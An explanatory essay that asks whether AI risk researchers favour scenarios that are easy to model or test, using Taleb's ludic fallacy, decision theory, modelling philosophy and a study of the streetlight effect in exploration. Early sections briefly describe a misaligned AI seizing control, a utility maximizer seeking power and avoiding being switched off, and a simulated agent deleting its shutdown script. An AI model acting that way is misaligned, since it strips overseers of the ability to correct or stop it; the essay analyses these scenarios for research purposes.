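# The ludic fallacy and the streetlight effect in the choice of AI risk scenarios

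## AI risk scenarios and the charge of bias

Researchers who study how advanced artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe have no past cases to examine, so they work from descriptions of possible futures. In these scenarios, an AI system might seize control of a country's infrastructure, a terrorist might get expert help from a chatbot, or people might gradually become unnecessary to the economy. The scenarios researchers choose shape what companies test for and what governments regulate.

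Critics charge that AI risk researchers favor scenarios that fit a neat model or a repeatable test, and leave unexamined the processes that are harder to model or test, even where those may matter more. Two names for this kind of mistake are the ludic fallacy, which is treating the world as a game with known rules, and the streetlight effect, which is searching where searching is easy. The charge needs a more exact statement before it can be judged.

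### Threat models, scenarios and forecasts

A threat model is an account of how advanced AI leads to catastrophe. Rohin Shah's *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* divides it into a development model, which describes how people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a risk model, which describes how AGI then causes an existential catastrophe. Shah uses "AGI" as a deliberately vague term for any powerful AI system.

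The split is useful because familiar arguments often have only one half. A utility maximizer is an agent that always picks the action with the best expected score on some fixed measure of outcomes. Whatever the measure, such an agent can usually score higher with more power and resources, and it has a reason to avoid being switched off. This risk model suggests remedies, such as agents that optimise only mildly or agents that learn the right measure from human behaviour. But Shah has no answer to how likely real AGI is to resemble a utility maximizer, because the argument doesn't explain how anyone would build one. Large language models have the opposite gap. They are a plausible route to AGI, but that alone doesn't explain why disaster would follow, so Shah has no answer to what would avert it.

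In Shah's own candidate scenario, a neural network trained on diverse tasks develops general skills. Then something in the world changes, such as the start of a pandemic, and the system adapts and continues to have large effects but no longer does what people want. Even so, Shah concluded that the field did not yet have compelling examples.

Some writers use "threat model" more narrowly. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, reserve threat modelling for cases that usually involve an adversary who means harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses "risk pathways" to avoid implying an adversary. Shah's sense suits this subject because it doesn't require an adversary, and several of the scenarios below have none.

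A scenario is one concrete course of events that a threat model allows. Shah's threat model would allow a scenario in which an AI system that manages hospital supplies misreads a pandemic, and also one about a trading system in a financial panic. A scenario's mechanism is the causal process that does the damage.

Climate science has a clear account of how a scenario differs from a forecast. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, describes a scenario in *Definitions and Role of Scenarios* as a coherent, internally consistent and plausible picture of one way the future could unfold. A projection becomes a forecast when someone calls it "most likely". The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) adds that scenarios have no likelihoods attached. A scenario with a 1% chance of happening can therefore deserve years of study,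 and studying it doesn't make it more likely. It is easy to confuse the two terms when writing about AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, includes two well-known stories about the future of AI in an appendix headed "Forecasting Scenarios".

### Four families of scenario

Surveys of AI catastrophe sort the scenarios in different ways, but four types recur. One is sudden takeover, in which a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from what its developers intended) quickly becomes far more capable than people and uses that advantage to seize control. Another is misuse, in which an AI obeys a user who wants to make a pathogen or attack the power grid.

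*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which people gradually lose influence, with no rebellious machine or criminal involved. Economies, states and cultures come to depend less on people and so serve them less and less.

Other failures arise from interactions among many AI systems and institutions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a safety strategy at Google DeepMind, calls these structural risks, meaning harms that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is a small precedent. High-frequency trading algorithms reacted to one very large sell order, and leading US share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion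 of market value.

The categories of AI risk can overlap. Chin uses the Flash Crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control because automated trading took years to spread before it failed in minutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts loss of control under "malfunctions" but labour-market effects and risks to human autonomy under "systemic risks", so a slow decline in human influence could fit either category.

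### Clean and messy

A scenario is clean when a researcher can capture it in a model with few actors, fixed rules and defined quantities. One example is a simulated company network containing one AI agent, whose only goal is to finish a task before an administrator shuts it down. The researcher wrote the network's rules, knows every action open to the agent, and can define sabotage as, for instance, deleting the shutdown script. The researcher can run the simulation a thousand times to measure the rate of sabotage, then change one line of the agent's instructions and run it another thousand times to measure the effect.

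In another scenario, a large insurer replaces its claims staff with AI, and its rivals follow to keep their prices down. The people who lost their jobs vote for a party that promises a tax on automation. The insurers threaten to move abroad, and the government, which by now gets much of its revenue from companies like these, weakens the tax. Each of them is responding to the others, and each response changes the situation for everyone else. Nobody can list in advance what a parliament might do. "Human influence", the quantity at stake, has no agreed unit, and the whole process happens only once.

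Chin offers a rough way to sort real risks along these lines, scoring six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions. Two of the dimensions bear directly on the contrast. One is whether the harm comes from a single agent or from interactions among many, and the other is whether the causal path is linear or runs through feedback loops and cascades.

| Risk, as Chin scores it | Agents | Causal path | Basis for the tests leading AI companies typically run |
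|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Single | Linear | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Single | Linear | Yes |
| Sudden loss of control | Single | Linear | Yes |
| Gradual loss of control | Many | Non-linear | No |
| Environmental harm | Variable | Linear | No |
| Geopolitical conflict | Variable | Non-linear | No |

Chin scores all three of the risks that companies typically test for as single-agent and linear. This is suggestive, but it is one author's scoring of six risks. Chin also chose the other three partly because they had different combinations of features, so some of the contrast between the top and bottom of the table results from that choice.

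Chin's attempt to draw a causal pathway for each risk is as instructive as the scores. Chin could not name a triggering event for geopolitical conflict and wrote that any event might do. Chin also notes that arguments for sudden takeover typically leave out the physical steps, and the paper had to borrow a pathway from a work of fiction. Leaving out details can make a scenario look tidy, which may be why sudden takeover looks tidier than geopolitical conflict.

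Messy subjects can also receive clean treatment, and Jedlička (2026) criticises the literature on gradual change for this. *Why do we need social singularity?* examines two prominent gradual scenarios, one of them by Kulveit and colleagues, and finds that every feedback loop in them reinforces the danger. Nobody in these scenarios organises, strikes or changes course, and society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička also cites a model of runaway AI self-improvement in which limits on resources are the only outside disruption. Clean and messy are therefore matters of degree, and they describe a model as much as its subject.

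### The charge as an argument

In its strongest form the complaint has three premises:

1. How easy a scenario is to model or test partly decides whether researchers analyse it.
2. Ease is a poor guide to danger.
3. Researchers and their readers then treat the scenarios they have analysed as most of the risk.

The conclusion is that both attention and risk estimates lean towards clean scenarios by more than the dangers justify.

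Premises 1 and 2 are enough for the claim about attention, but the claim about estimates also needs premise 3. Suppose clean scenarios together carry a 6% chance of catastrophe and messy ones add another 4%. A researcher who studies only the clean scenarios, and says so, can publish the 6% figure without misleading anyone. If readers take 6% for the total, they underestimate the danger by four percentage points. A funder who makes the same mistake and divides money in proportion to risk gives nothing to work on messy scenarios, which should get 40%. A clean model that omits resistance, accidents and delay may also overestimate the chance of its own scenario.

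Evidence for premise 1 would be researchers saying they chose a topic because it was easy to study, or a surge of work on a topic as soon as a new measuring tool appeared, with no change in anyone's view of the danger. Steady work on hard topics would count against it, as would a match between research effort and independent judgements of risk. Touzet and colleagues surveyed published attempts to quantify AI risk and concluded that which risks get quantified depends more on which measurements are available than on which risks have priority. They based this conclusion on their expert reading of the literature, not on a count.

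The Google DeepMind paper is more revealing, because Shah and colleagues leave out two areas of risk for different reasons. They leave out AI mistakes, meaning harm that the system did not predict, mainly because they think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. They leave out structural risks because each one often needs its own approach and because a developer has little power over the norms and institutions involved. They do not say that structural risks are small. Leaving them out on these grounds openly applies premise 1, though it also has an innocent reading, which is that a company can sensibly leave work to others who are better placed to do it, provided that somebody does it.

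Premise 2 is harder to test. It holds only that how easy a scenario is to study should tell us little about how dangerous it is; messy scenarios need not be more dangerous. Testing this directly would require a record of AI catastrophes, and there is none. Substitutes include disasters in other fields, incidents with AI systems already in use, and experts' probability estimates. The premise gains support if harm has repeatedly come by routes that analysts skipped because they were hard to model. It loses support if results from simple models keep holding up in messy settings, or if the worst dangers turn out to be simple, as they would be if one capable system with a bad goal were enough to cause a catastrophe. Experts' estimates are the weakest substitute, because the experts formed their views by reading the literature whose balance is in dispute.

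Evidence for premise 3 would be an inference from "we tested this" to "this is safe", or an estimate of total risk built only from the pathways someone could model. Touzet and colleagues report that public attempts at risk estimation mostly measure what a model can do, and they object that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and cannot replace one. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly complains that even some prominent critics of AI development treat alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend, as the central solution to AI risk. Explicit limits of scope, such as those in the Google DeepMind paper, are evidence against the premise, and so are research agendas that widen over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, made the resilience of society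 a fourth main area of research, beside risk assessment, development and control. However, its stated reason was a growing number of misuse and malfunction incidents, rather than concern about slow institutional drift. Risk estimates may also leave out a risk that a report covers at length.

### The same charge from opposite sides

People who disagree about almost everything else in AI safety make versions of this charge. One group holds that the field neglects society and present harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that researchers tend to define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems, and so marginalize work on bias, misinformation and privacy without good reason. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that vivid catastrophes and countable incidents draw attention away from harms that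 build up through daily use. They offer three explanations: slow harms lack a striking event, their causes are hard to attribute, and their effects are hard to measure. The last two concern how easy a harm is to study, as premise 1 requires. The first concerns a different bias, because a striking event such as a nuclear war started by AI can be easy to imagine but very hard to model.

The other group thinks the field avoids the hardest part of aligning a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) and works on easier problems instead. John Wentworth makes this complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024).

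One set of figures gives some support to both groups of critics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classifies 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and finds that 72% fall into three subfields: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to expose its faults) and alignment training. It also finds that about 1% study people and that catastrophic risks are almost absent, although these risks motivate the field's public case. If that is right, talk about AI safety is mostly about future catastrophe, while most published research is about the models themselves.

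Topics that one field neglects may be studied in another. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the vocabulary of AI safety and AI ethics papers. It finds that only the ethics papers discuss methods for involving the people affected, and that they give far more prominence to AI's current and near-term effects on labour and the environment. If AI safety researchers neglect a topic, that is therefore weaker evidence that everyone neglects it, unless the people who estimate catastrophic risk read only the safety papers.

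Both groups accept premise 1 but disagree about where the danger lies and what makes the neglected work hard. Researchers call a problem tractable when they can model it, measure it or make progress on it with the methods and time they have. The effect of AI on a society is hard to study because it is messy. Aligning a single superintelligent agent can be a clean problem, with one actor and one goal, and still be intractable because nobody knows how to begin. A finding that researchers avoid hard theory would therefore support premise 1 without showing that they avoid messy mechanisms.

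## The ludic fallacy: treating the world as a game with known rules

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about chance, coined the term "ludic fallacy" from the Latin word for game. The glossary of his book *The Black Swan* (2007) defines it as "basing studies of chance on the narrow world of games and dice". A roulette player knows how many pockets the wheel has and what each bet pays. Outside the casino, Taleb argues, people face additional uncertainty because they don't know the rules.

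Taleb treats the fallacy as one case of "platonicity", a focus on pure, well-defined objects such as triangles while ignoring messier and less tractable ones. The *Glossary* also defines "nerd knowledge", the belief that whatever can't be treated this way doesn't exist or isn't worth considering. Platonicity is close to premise 1 of the charge against AI risk research, that researchers choose what to analyse partly by how easy it is. Nerd knowledge is close to premise 3, that people then treat what they have analysed as most of the risk.

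### Ninety-nine heads

Taleb's draft chapter *The Ludic Fallacy, or the Uncertainty of the Nerd* features two invented characters: Dr John, an engineer turned actuary, and Fat Tony, a dealmaker who is good at spotting suckers. Taleb tells them to assume that a coin is fair, says it has come up heads 99 times in a row, and asks for the odds of tails on the next throw. Dr John answers one half, but Tony answers no more than 1% because the coin must be loaded.

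Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how strong Tony's case is. In its simplest form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that, before the first throw, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the coin has two heads, and that otherwise it is fair. A two-headed coin is certain to give 99 heads in 99 throws, while a fair coin does so with probability 1/2^99. The likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two hypotheses predict the result, is therefore 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29. Multiplying this by the prior odds of about one to a million gives posterior odds of about 6 × 10^23 to 1 that the coin has two heads. Tails is possible only if the coin is fair, and then only half the time, so the probability of tails on the next throw is about 8 × 10^-25.

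Tony could have become suspicious much sooner. Since 2^20 is slightly more than a million, 20 heads in a row are enough to make the two hypotheses about equally likely. His 1% fits a different calculation, in which every degree of loading is equally likely at the start. Under that assumption, a formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a 1 in 101 chance of tails after 99 straight heads.

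Dr John's arithmetic is correct, and he did what Taleb told him to do. He would make a mistake only if he bet real money on his answer, because he would then be assigning a probability of one to the coin being fair and zero to it having two heads. Ninety-nine heads in a row favor a two-headed coin by a factor of 2^99, but zero times 2^99 is still zero, so even a million heads wouldn't change his mind.

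The example is therefore a poor argument against probability theory, since Bayes' rule corrects the estimate of anyone who assigns even a tiny probability to the stated rules being false. But to do the calculation, someone first had to think of a two-headed coin. Suppose instead that the coin is fair and the person throwing it is lying about the results. The true chance of tails is then one half, and the calculation above, which considered only two kinds of coin, is wrong by a factor of more than 10^23.

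Taleb credits another example to his colleague Mark Spitznagel. Competitive fighting trains athletes to concentrate on what the rules allow and to ignore everything else, such as a kick to the groin or a surprise knife. A gold medallist might therefore be especially vulnerable in a real fight. Taleb gives no evidence for this, and a medallist would presumably still beat most unarmed attackers. But unlike the coin example, this one involves an opponent who has a reason to look for moves that the rules leave out.

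### Small worlds, risk and uncertainty

The statistician Leonard Savage had set limits on this kind of reasoning half a century earlier. *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) lists axioms for consistent choice. Anyone who obeys them acts as if they had given every possible state of the world a probability and every outcome a value, and picked the option with the highest expected value. Savage meant the theory only for "small worlds", in which the decision maker can list all the possible states and outcomes in advance. Binmore (2017) points out in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory anywhere else.

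Savage limited his theory to small worlds, where people can always look before they leap. In a large world, he wrote, they have to cross some bridges when they come to them. He was strict about this limit because his axioms require only consistency, and a person can be consistently wrong. On Binmore's reading, the decision maker does the important work before any calculation. She imagines every piece of information that might arrive, asks what she would believe after each one, and adjusts those beliefs until they are consistent. Bayes' rule then only saves her from having to remember them all.

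Leonard Savage named two activities that nobody could plan by working out every possible outcome in advance: a picnic and a game of chess. His son quotes the remark in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (Sam Savage, 2020). Chess seems an odd example, since Binmore counts a game as a small world almost by definition. But a chess player who knows every legal move still can't follow them all to the end of the game, though a faster computer helps. The ludic fallacy is about problems like planning a picnic, where a faster computer doesn't help because the planner can't finish the list of things that might go wrong.

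In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can calculate the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. An example that Binmore borrows from Daniel Ellsberg illustrates the difference. An urn holds 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing a red ball is one third, which is a risk in Knight's sense. The chance of drawing a white ball is uncertain, because it could be anywhere from zero to two thirds.

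Even this urn is a small world, because the ball can only be red, black or white. A blue ball would be a different kind of surprise, because it was not on the list of possible outcomes. Binmore suggests that someone surprised in this way should keep her old probabilities for the events on her original list and give each new event only a lower and an upper bound on its probability. The bounds may be so wide that they are almost useless for making a decision, but they accurately reflect how little she knows.

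Taleb dismisses Knight's distinction as artificial because he thinks calculable risks hardly exist outside the laboratory. This is an exaggeration, since life insurers set prices from tables of death rates and mostly stay in business. Taleb's dismissal also hides how similar his view is to Knight's. In an abstract reprinted in MacTutor's *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan*, the economist P. Davidson argues that Taleb's idea of uncertainty is equivalent to Knight's.

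### When using a model is a fallacy

Every model leaves something out, so an omission alone can't make its use a fallacy. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, offers a helpful way to think about this. To analyse a decision by expected value is to argue by analogy, comparing the decision with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy may be good or bad. Three conditions together pick out the bad cases:

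1. The model omits a move or event that could change the answer.
2. Someone applies the conclusion outside the model.
3. That person makes no allowance for the omission.

The conditions apply to how a model is used, so whether the same model meets them can depend on who is using it. An allowance might be a wider range of estimates, money held in reserve, or a stated probability that the model is wrong.

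Taleb's main example is a Las Vegas casino. By his account, it spent hundreds of millions of dollars on gambling theory and surveillance, but its worst troubles had other causes. A tiger maimed the star of its main show, and the casino lost about $100 million as a result. An angry contractor tried to blow up the casino. An employee who should have sent tax forms to the government hid them in boxes under his desk for years, and the casino paid a huge fine. The owner broke gambling laws by using casino money to ransom his kidnapped daughter. Taleb roughly calculates that such events, including disasters narrowly avoided, outweighed the risks in the casino's models by nearly 1,000 to 1.

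Whether the casino committed the fallacy depends on what its managers wanted to know. If they used the gambling model to predict a roulette table's yearly income, the first condition fails, because a tiger doesn't change the odds on a wheel. If they used it to decide what could ruin the company, the first two conditions hold. The third is less clear, because the managers had looked beyond the gambling tables and considered that the tiger might jump into the crowd, but they still missed what happened.

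The 1,000-to-1 figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. Gambling losses may have been small because the surveillance worked. The figure also includes disasters that never happened, and Taleb doesn't explain how he priced them.

A chess engine choosing a move does not commit the ludic fallacy. It may misjudge a position because it can't search far enough, but that is a calculation error in a game whose rules are complete. A spectator could still commit the fallacy by betting his savings on White because the engine rates White's position as winning. If White's player faints or runs out of time, the spectator loses his money even though the engine was right about the board.

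War games are the hardest of the three cases. Officers play them to learn about real wars, so the second condition nearly always holds. The first usually holds too, because a real enemy will look for moves that the rulebook omits. The judgement then depends on the third condition, whether the officers allow for what the game leaves out. Commanders make this allowance when they use the game to find weak points in a supply line and keep troops in reserve for whatever it left out, but not when they read the final score as a forecast. Taleb met defence officials at a symposium in the casino and thought they were more honest about uncertainty than academics or executives, though he based this impression on a single meeting.

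The same test can apply to models of AI risk, such as those that treat an AI system as a perfectly rational agent or AI development as a race between two players.

### What statisticians made of Taleb

*The American Statistician* published several responses to *The Black Swan* in 2007, and MacTutor reprints extracts. One reviewer, R. Lund, agreed with Taleb that the extremes of a distribution often matter more than its average. But he asked what exactly the casino model was a model of, and what the data represented. A model of gambling losses isn't faulty just because it fails to predict a kidnapping. In effect, Lund was asking whether anyone had applied the model outside its subject, which is the second condition.

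The journal's editors, P. H. Westfall and J. M. Hilbe, recommended the book for its ideas but thought Taleb had broken his own rule by generalizing from a small, biased sample. In their view, he had met a few statisticians who ignored extreme values and concluded that all statisticians did. A. Brown, a friend of Taleb's, called him "maybe 20 percent wrong" and complained that he didn't know whole subfields of statistics.

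Part of the quarrel arises because Taleb combines two complaints. He calls the bell curve an application of the ludic fallacy because it makes extreme events far too rare in areas such as share prices. Statisticians can correct that with a curve that gives more weight to extremes. Taleb's deeper concern, as Lund saw, was events missing from the data, such as the tiger, which no choice of curve would have put into a model of gambling losses.

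Taleb's reply in the same issue was milder than his book. He said he criticised statistics only in a narrow but important set of circumstances, and he praised its success in areas such as gambling theory, thermodynamics and measurement error. He also accepted its use where mistakes do little harm.

### In defence of false models

Sam Savage answers Taleb by describing a "ludic fallacy fallacy", the attempt to model real life without first understanding simple games of chance. He compares two models of an airliner, a paper plane and a toy made of plastic blocks. The toy looks more like an airliner, but an engineer can learn more about flight from the paper plane because it flies. Savage agrees that nobody can model an economy as if it were a dice game, but he argues that someone who gets the dice game wrong won't do better with the economy.

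The ecologist Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that a model that included everything would also be useless. A faithful model of several species evolving together might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Nobody could solve the equations, and even if someone could, the solution would mean nothing to people. Ecologists therefore give up some generality, realism or precision to get more of the others.

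Levins judged a simplification by the question it was used to answer. The founders of population genetics assumed a constant environment, although they knew environments change. They were asking whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effect lies between the effects of those two constant values, so the simplification couldn't change their answer. By 1966 biologists were asking how species respond to varied environments, and the same assumption would have removed what they wanted to study.

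It is often unclear whether a model's result reflects nature or the model's simplifications. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways, and trusting the results they share. As he put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Three of his models predicted that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. Two of them ignored genetics, so he built the third around a simple genetic system.

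He also gave an example of a result that fails when the model changes. A standard equation for population growth can imply that fast-breeding species have smaller average populations. Levins noted that adding a term for deaths from outside predators, which are like a move left out of a game's rules, can reverse this. If r is the growth rate, K the largest population the environment can support and p the death rate from predators, the population settles at K(1 − p/r). With p at 0.1, a species with a growth rate of 0.2 reaches half of K, and one with a growth rate of 0.5 reaches 80% of it.

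Agreement among models is reassuring only if they don't all omit the same factor. Levins conceded that general models leave out factors with large effects in rare cases, and these cases are the ones that worry Taleb.

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt, in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*, makes the bolder claim that a model's errors can help researchers find a better one. His main example is the mapping of fruit fly genes in the 1910s. Paired chromosomes swap segments when they cross over each other, and two genes on the same chromosome are more likely to be separated if they are far apart. Alfred Sturtevant therefore used the frequency of separation to measure distance and placed the genes along a line. The distances added up for genes close together, but the measured distance between genes far apart was less than the sum of the shorter distances between them, and the shortfall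 grew with distance.

The pattern pointed to the cause. If chromosomes cross twice between two genes, the second crossing puts the genes back together, and the experimenter counts no crossing at all. In 1919 J. B. S. Haldane worked out what would happen if crossings occurred at random:

R = ½(1 − e^(−2D))

D is the true map distance and R is the measured frequency of separation. At a distance of 0.05 the formula gives an R of 0.048, which is almost equal to D, but at 0.5 it gives only 0.32. Measurements from real flies fell between Haldane's curve and the straight line, which fitted the idea that one crossing makes another less likely nearby. Both models were false, but the geneticists could tell from the mismatch which assumption to change.

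*Evolution and the Metabolism of Error*, a later chapter by Wimsatt, extends the idea to heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use to simplify problems. Heuristics err systematically, so someone who understands how one works can predict where it will fail and often in which direction. Wimsatt compares heuristics to the instinct of the goldtail moth caterpillar, which crawls towards light. In spring this takes it to the top of a plant, where the new leaves are. In a maze with a light at one end and leaves at the other, it crawls away from its food.

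Wimsatt describes one such bias: scientists who explain a system by its parts tend to ignore its surroundings or hold them constant. When the model fails, they often add detail to the parts even if the surroundings were the problem. A researcher with this bias would describe an AI agent in detail but treat the society around it as fixed. The resulting scenario would probably leave out how governments, rival companies and the public react. Whether it would overstate or understate the risk is harder to predict, since those reactions could stop a dangerous system or make people more dependent on it.

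Wimsatt's geneticists could also find errors in their map by breeding more flies and comparing the results with it. AI risk researchers have no catastrophes to compare with their models, so they have to infer a model's gaps from how they built it.

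## The streetlight effect: searching where searching is easy

A gap in one researcher's model would matter less if other researchers studied what it leaves out. The streetlight effect is a reason to doubt that they do. It is the tendency to search where searching is easy or where information already exists, rather than in more valuable places.

The name comes from a joke. A policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight and helps him search. After a few minutes, the policeman asks whether he is sure he lost them there. The drunk says no, he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. John Wentworth opens *The Field of AI Alignment* with this version. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, traced the joke to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924, where a man searches Copley Square at midnight for a two-dollar bill he lost on Atlantic Avenue.

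The philosopher Abraham Kaplan applied the joke to science in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964). He thought that "the principle of the drunkard's search" spoiled much work in the behavioral sciences. His "law of the instrument", which Karl Weick quotes in a discussion of laboratory experiments, is that a small boy with a hammer finds that everything needs pounding. Kaplan added that scientists tend to describe a problem so that solving it takes the techniques they are good at.

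The drunk knows what he is looking for, so a policeman can expose his mistake by asking where he lost it. The same question wouldn't help the boy, because he has changed his idea of what the problem is. An economist who knows game theory well may make the boy's mistake by describing AI development as a race between two players without considering what else it resembles.

Kaplan was fairly tolerant of the boy with the hammer. He thought someone with a new idea should push it as far as it will go and leave others to hold it back. He objected only when people who used one technique refused to count the others as science. But he also saw that the better people are trained to do something one way, the harder they find it to learn another.

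Later writers have applied the idea to measurements as well as topics. *The Third Cognitive Revolution* gives the example of influenza vaccines, which researchers judged for many years by the antibodies in people's blood. They were studying an important subject, but they may have been measuring what was easy to measure rather than what they needed to know.

### What people study and what they conclude

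The streetlight effect concerns what people study and the ludic fallacy concerns what they conclude, so either mistake can happen without the other. Premises 1 and 2 of the argument against AI risk research describe a streetlight effect: how easy a scenario is to analyse influences whether researchers study it, and ease of analysis is a poor guide to danger. Premise 3 is closer to the ludic fallacy.

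Human genetics shows the streetlight effect without the ludic fallacy. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and researchers give most of their attention to a familiar few. Dunham (2018) calls this a streetlight effect in *Human genes*. But geneticists don't conclude that the neglected genes do nothing, and several groups have published papers complaining about the neglect.

The ludic fallacy can occur without the streetlight effect. Suppose a navy builds a game of the war it fears most, although that war is very hard to simulate. The navy has chosen its subject by importance, but its admirals still commit the ludic fallacy if they treat the result as a forecast.

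An example from *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows how the two mistakes can combine. Developers can easily spot a language model's openly hostile statements about a group of people and train the model to stop making them, but the model may still link that group with unflattering ideas in ways that are harder to detect. A developer makes both mistakes by testing only for open hostility, because that test is easy, and then announcing that the model is unbiased.

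Casper and colleagues worry about a political form of the streetlight effect. Researchers can't easily predict most of AI's effects on society in a laboratory, so there is little evidence about them, and opponents of regulation can point to that lack. In 2024 several members of Congress argued against SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, partly because they saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The governor vetoed the bill and asked for an approach based on empirical evidence.

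Ease of searching explains only part of that episode. Mass casualties from AI were missing from the record because they hadn't happened, so a better instrument wouldn't have found them. A lack of evidence can also count against a danger, to the extent that somebody has looked in a way that would probably have found it.

### Five agents and five projects

A whole field can search too narrowly even if nobody in it is as foolish as the drunk in the joke. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024, revised June 2025) shows this with a simple model in which several agents, such as scientists or companies, choose among several projects. Each project has a low, medium or high payoff, and the agents know how common each payoff is but not which project has which.

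The game has two periods. In each period, agents take turns picking a project and can see what earlier agents picked. When all have chosen, everyone learns the payoffs of the chosen projects. In the second period, an agent can pick a project whose payoff is now public or try a new one. Her total is the sum of her two payoffs. Any number of agents can pick the same project and each still gets the full payoff, much as any number of scientists can build on a published result.

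In the paper's numerical example, there are five agents and five projects. A project pays 0 with probability 0.7, 6 with probability 0.1 and 15 with probability 0.2. The average value of an unknown project is therefore:

0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.6

If nobody knows anything at the start, all the projects look equally good. An agent gives up nothing by picking one that nobody else has picked, so the five agents try all five. The chance that at least one project yields 15 is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. In the second period everyone moves to the best project found, which yields about 11.0 on average. Each agent expects 3.6 in the first period and 11.0 in the second, or about 14.6 in total.

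Now suppose someone reveals a project worth 6 before the game starts. An agent who picks it twice gets 12 for certain. An agent who explores alone expects 3.6 in the first period. In the second period, she has a 20% chance of having found a project worth 15, and otherwise she returns to the one worth 6, for an average of 7.8. Her expected total is 11.4, so she does better by picking the known project twice. She would have even less reason to explore if she thought the others would, because she could wait for their results. All five agents reason this way, so nobody explores.

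| What the agents know at the start | What they do in the first period | Expected total for each agent | Chance of finding a 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Try all five projects | 14.6 | 67% |
| One project pays 0 | Try the other four | 13.5 | 59% |
| One project pays 6 | Take the 6 | 12 | 0% |
| One project pays 15 | Take the 15 | 30 | 100% |

All five agents know the odds, calculate correctly and choose what is best for themselves. But exploring also benefits agents who don't explore. A lone explorer would lose 0.6 on average, while the other four would gain 1.8 each, because they could all move to a better project if she found one. The group as a whole would gain 6.6.

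Knowing about the 6 isn't harmful in itself. If the agents could make a binding agreement, one of them would take the 6 while the other four explored. They would then average 15.4 each, which is more than they expect when they know nothing.

The middling payoff also has to fall within a fairly narrow range. With the other numbers in the example fixed, someone will explore anyway if the middling payoff is below about 5.5. If it is above about 7.5, taking it twice yields more than starting with no information. These limits would move if high payoffs were rarer or more common, and the range can disappear.

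Competition weakens the effect. Suppose only the first three agents to pick a project get paid for it. The other two then have to look elsewhere, even when everyone knows about the 6. If they explore two unknown projects, the chance of finding a 15 rises from zero to 36%.

### Gems behind mountains

To see whether people behave like the agents, Hoelzemann and colleagues recruited 180 participants in Vienna in December 2024 and paid them to play the game online. Groups of five looked for gems behind five mountains. Each mountain had a 60% chance of holding a topaz, a 20% chance of a ruby and a 20% chance of a diamond. In some rounds, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. Over 720 rounds, some groups started with no information and others started out knowing what one mountain held.

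In 480 of these rounds, any number of players could share a gem. Groups shown a ruby at the start earned about 5% less than groups shown nothing. Groups shown nothing found a diamond in every round that contained one, while groups shown a ruby found one in only 46% of such rounds. After adjusting for differences between sessions and payoffs, the researchers estimated the reduction at 56%. Showing players a topaz made no clear difference.

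The timing of the losses also fits the model. Groups that could see a ruby earned more than uninformed groups in the first period but less in the second, when the uninformed groups could move to a diamond.

But the players explored more than the model predicts. Its agents would try none of the unknown mountains after seeing a ruby, whereas the players tried 45% of them. Those who had taken more risks in a separate gambling task were more likely to pass up the ruby. A group can therefore escape the trap if some of its members like risk, although taking the risk leaves those members worse off on average.

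The effect weakened as rivalry grew. When only three players could profit from the same mountain, seeing a ruby no longer reduced a group's earnings, but the group still explored about 20 percentage points less. Discoveries fell by about 24 points, although this estimate comes from only 90 rounds and is statistically weak. When only one player could profit, the ruby had no effect on exploration or discovery.

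The players knew the odds and the rules, and all the payoffs lay in the range where the model predicts the effect. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to these incentives when they face them. Concluding from it alone that scientists search the same way would come close to the ludic fallacy.

### The search for disease genes

Hoelzemann and colleagues also looked for evidence outside the laboratory, in how scientists find the genes behind human diseases. One of their cases is Tangier disease, a rare condition that causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol. A 1982 study found a moderate link to the gene APOA1, and later researchers followed that lead. But the disease comes from mutations in another gene, ABCA1, which nobody identified until 1999.

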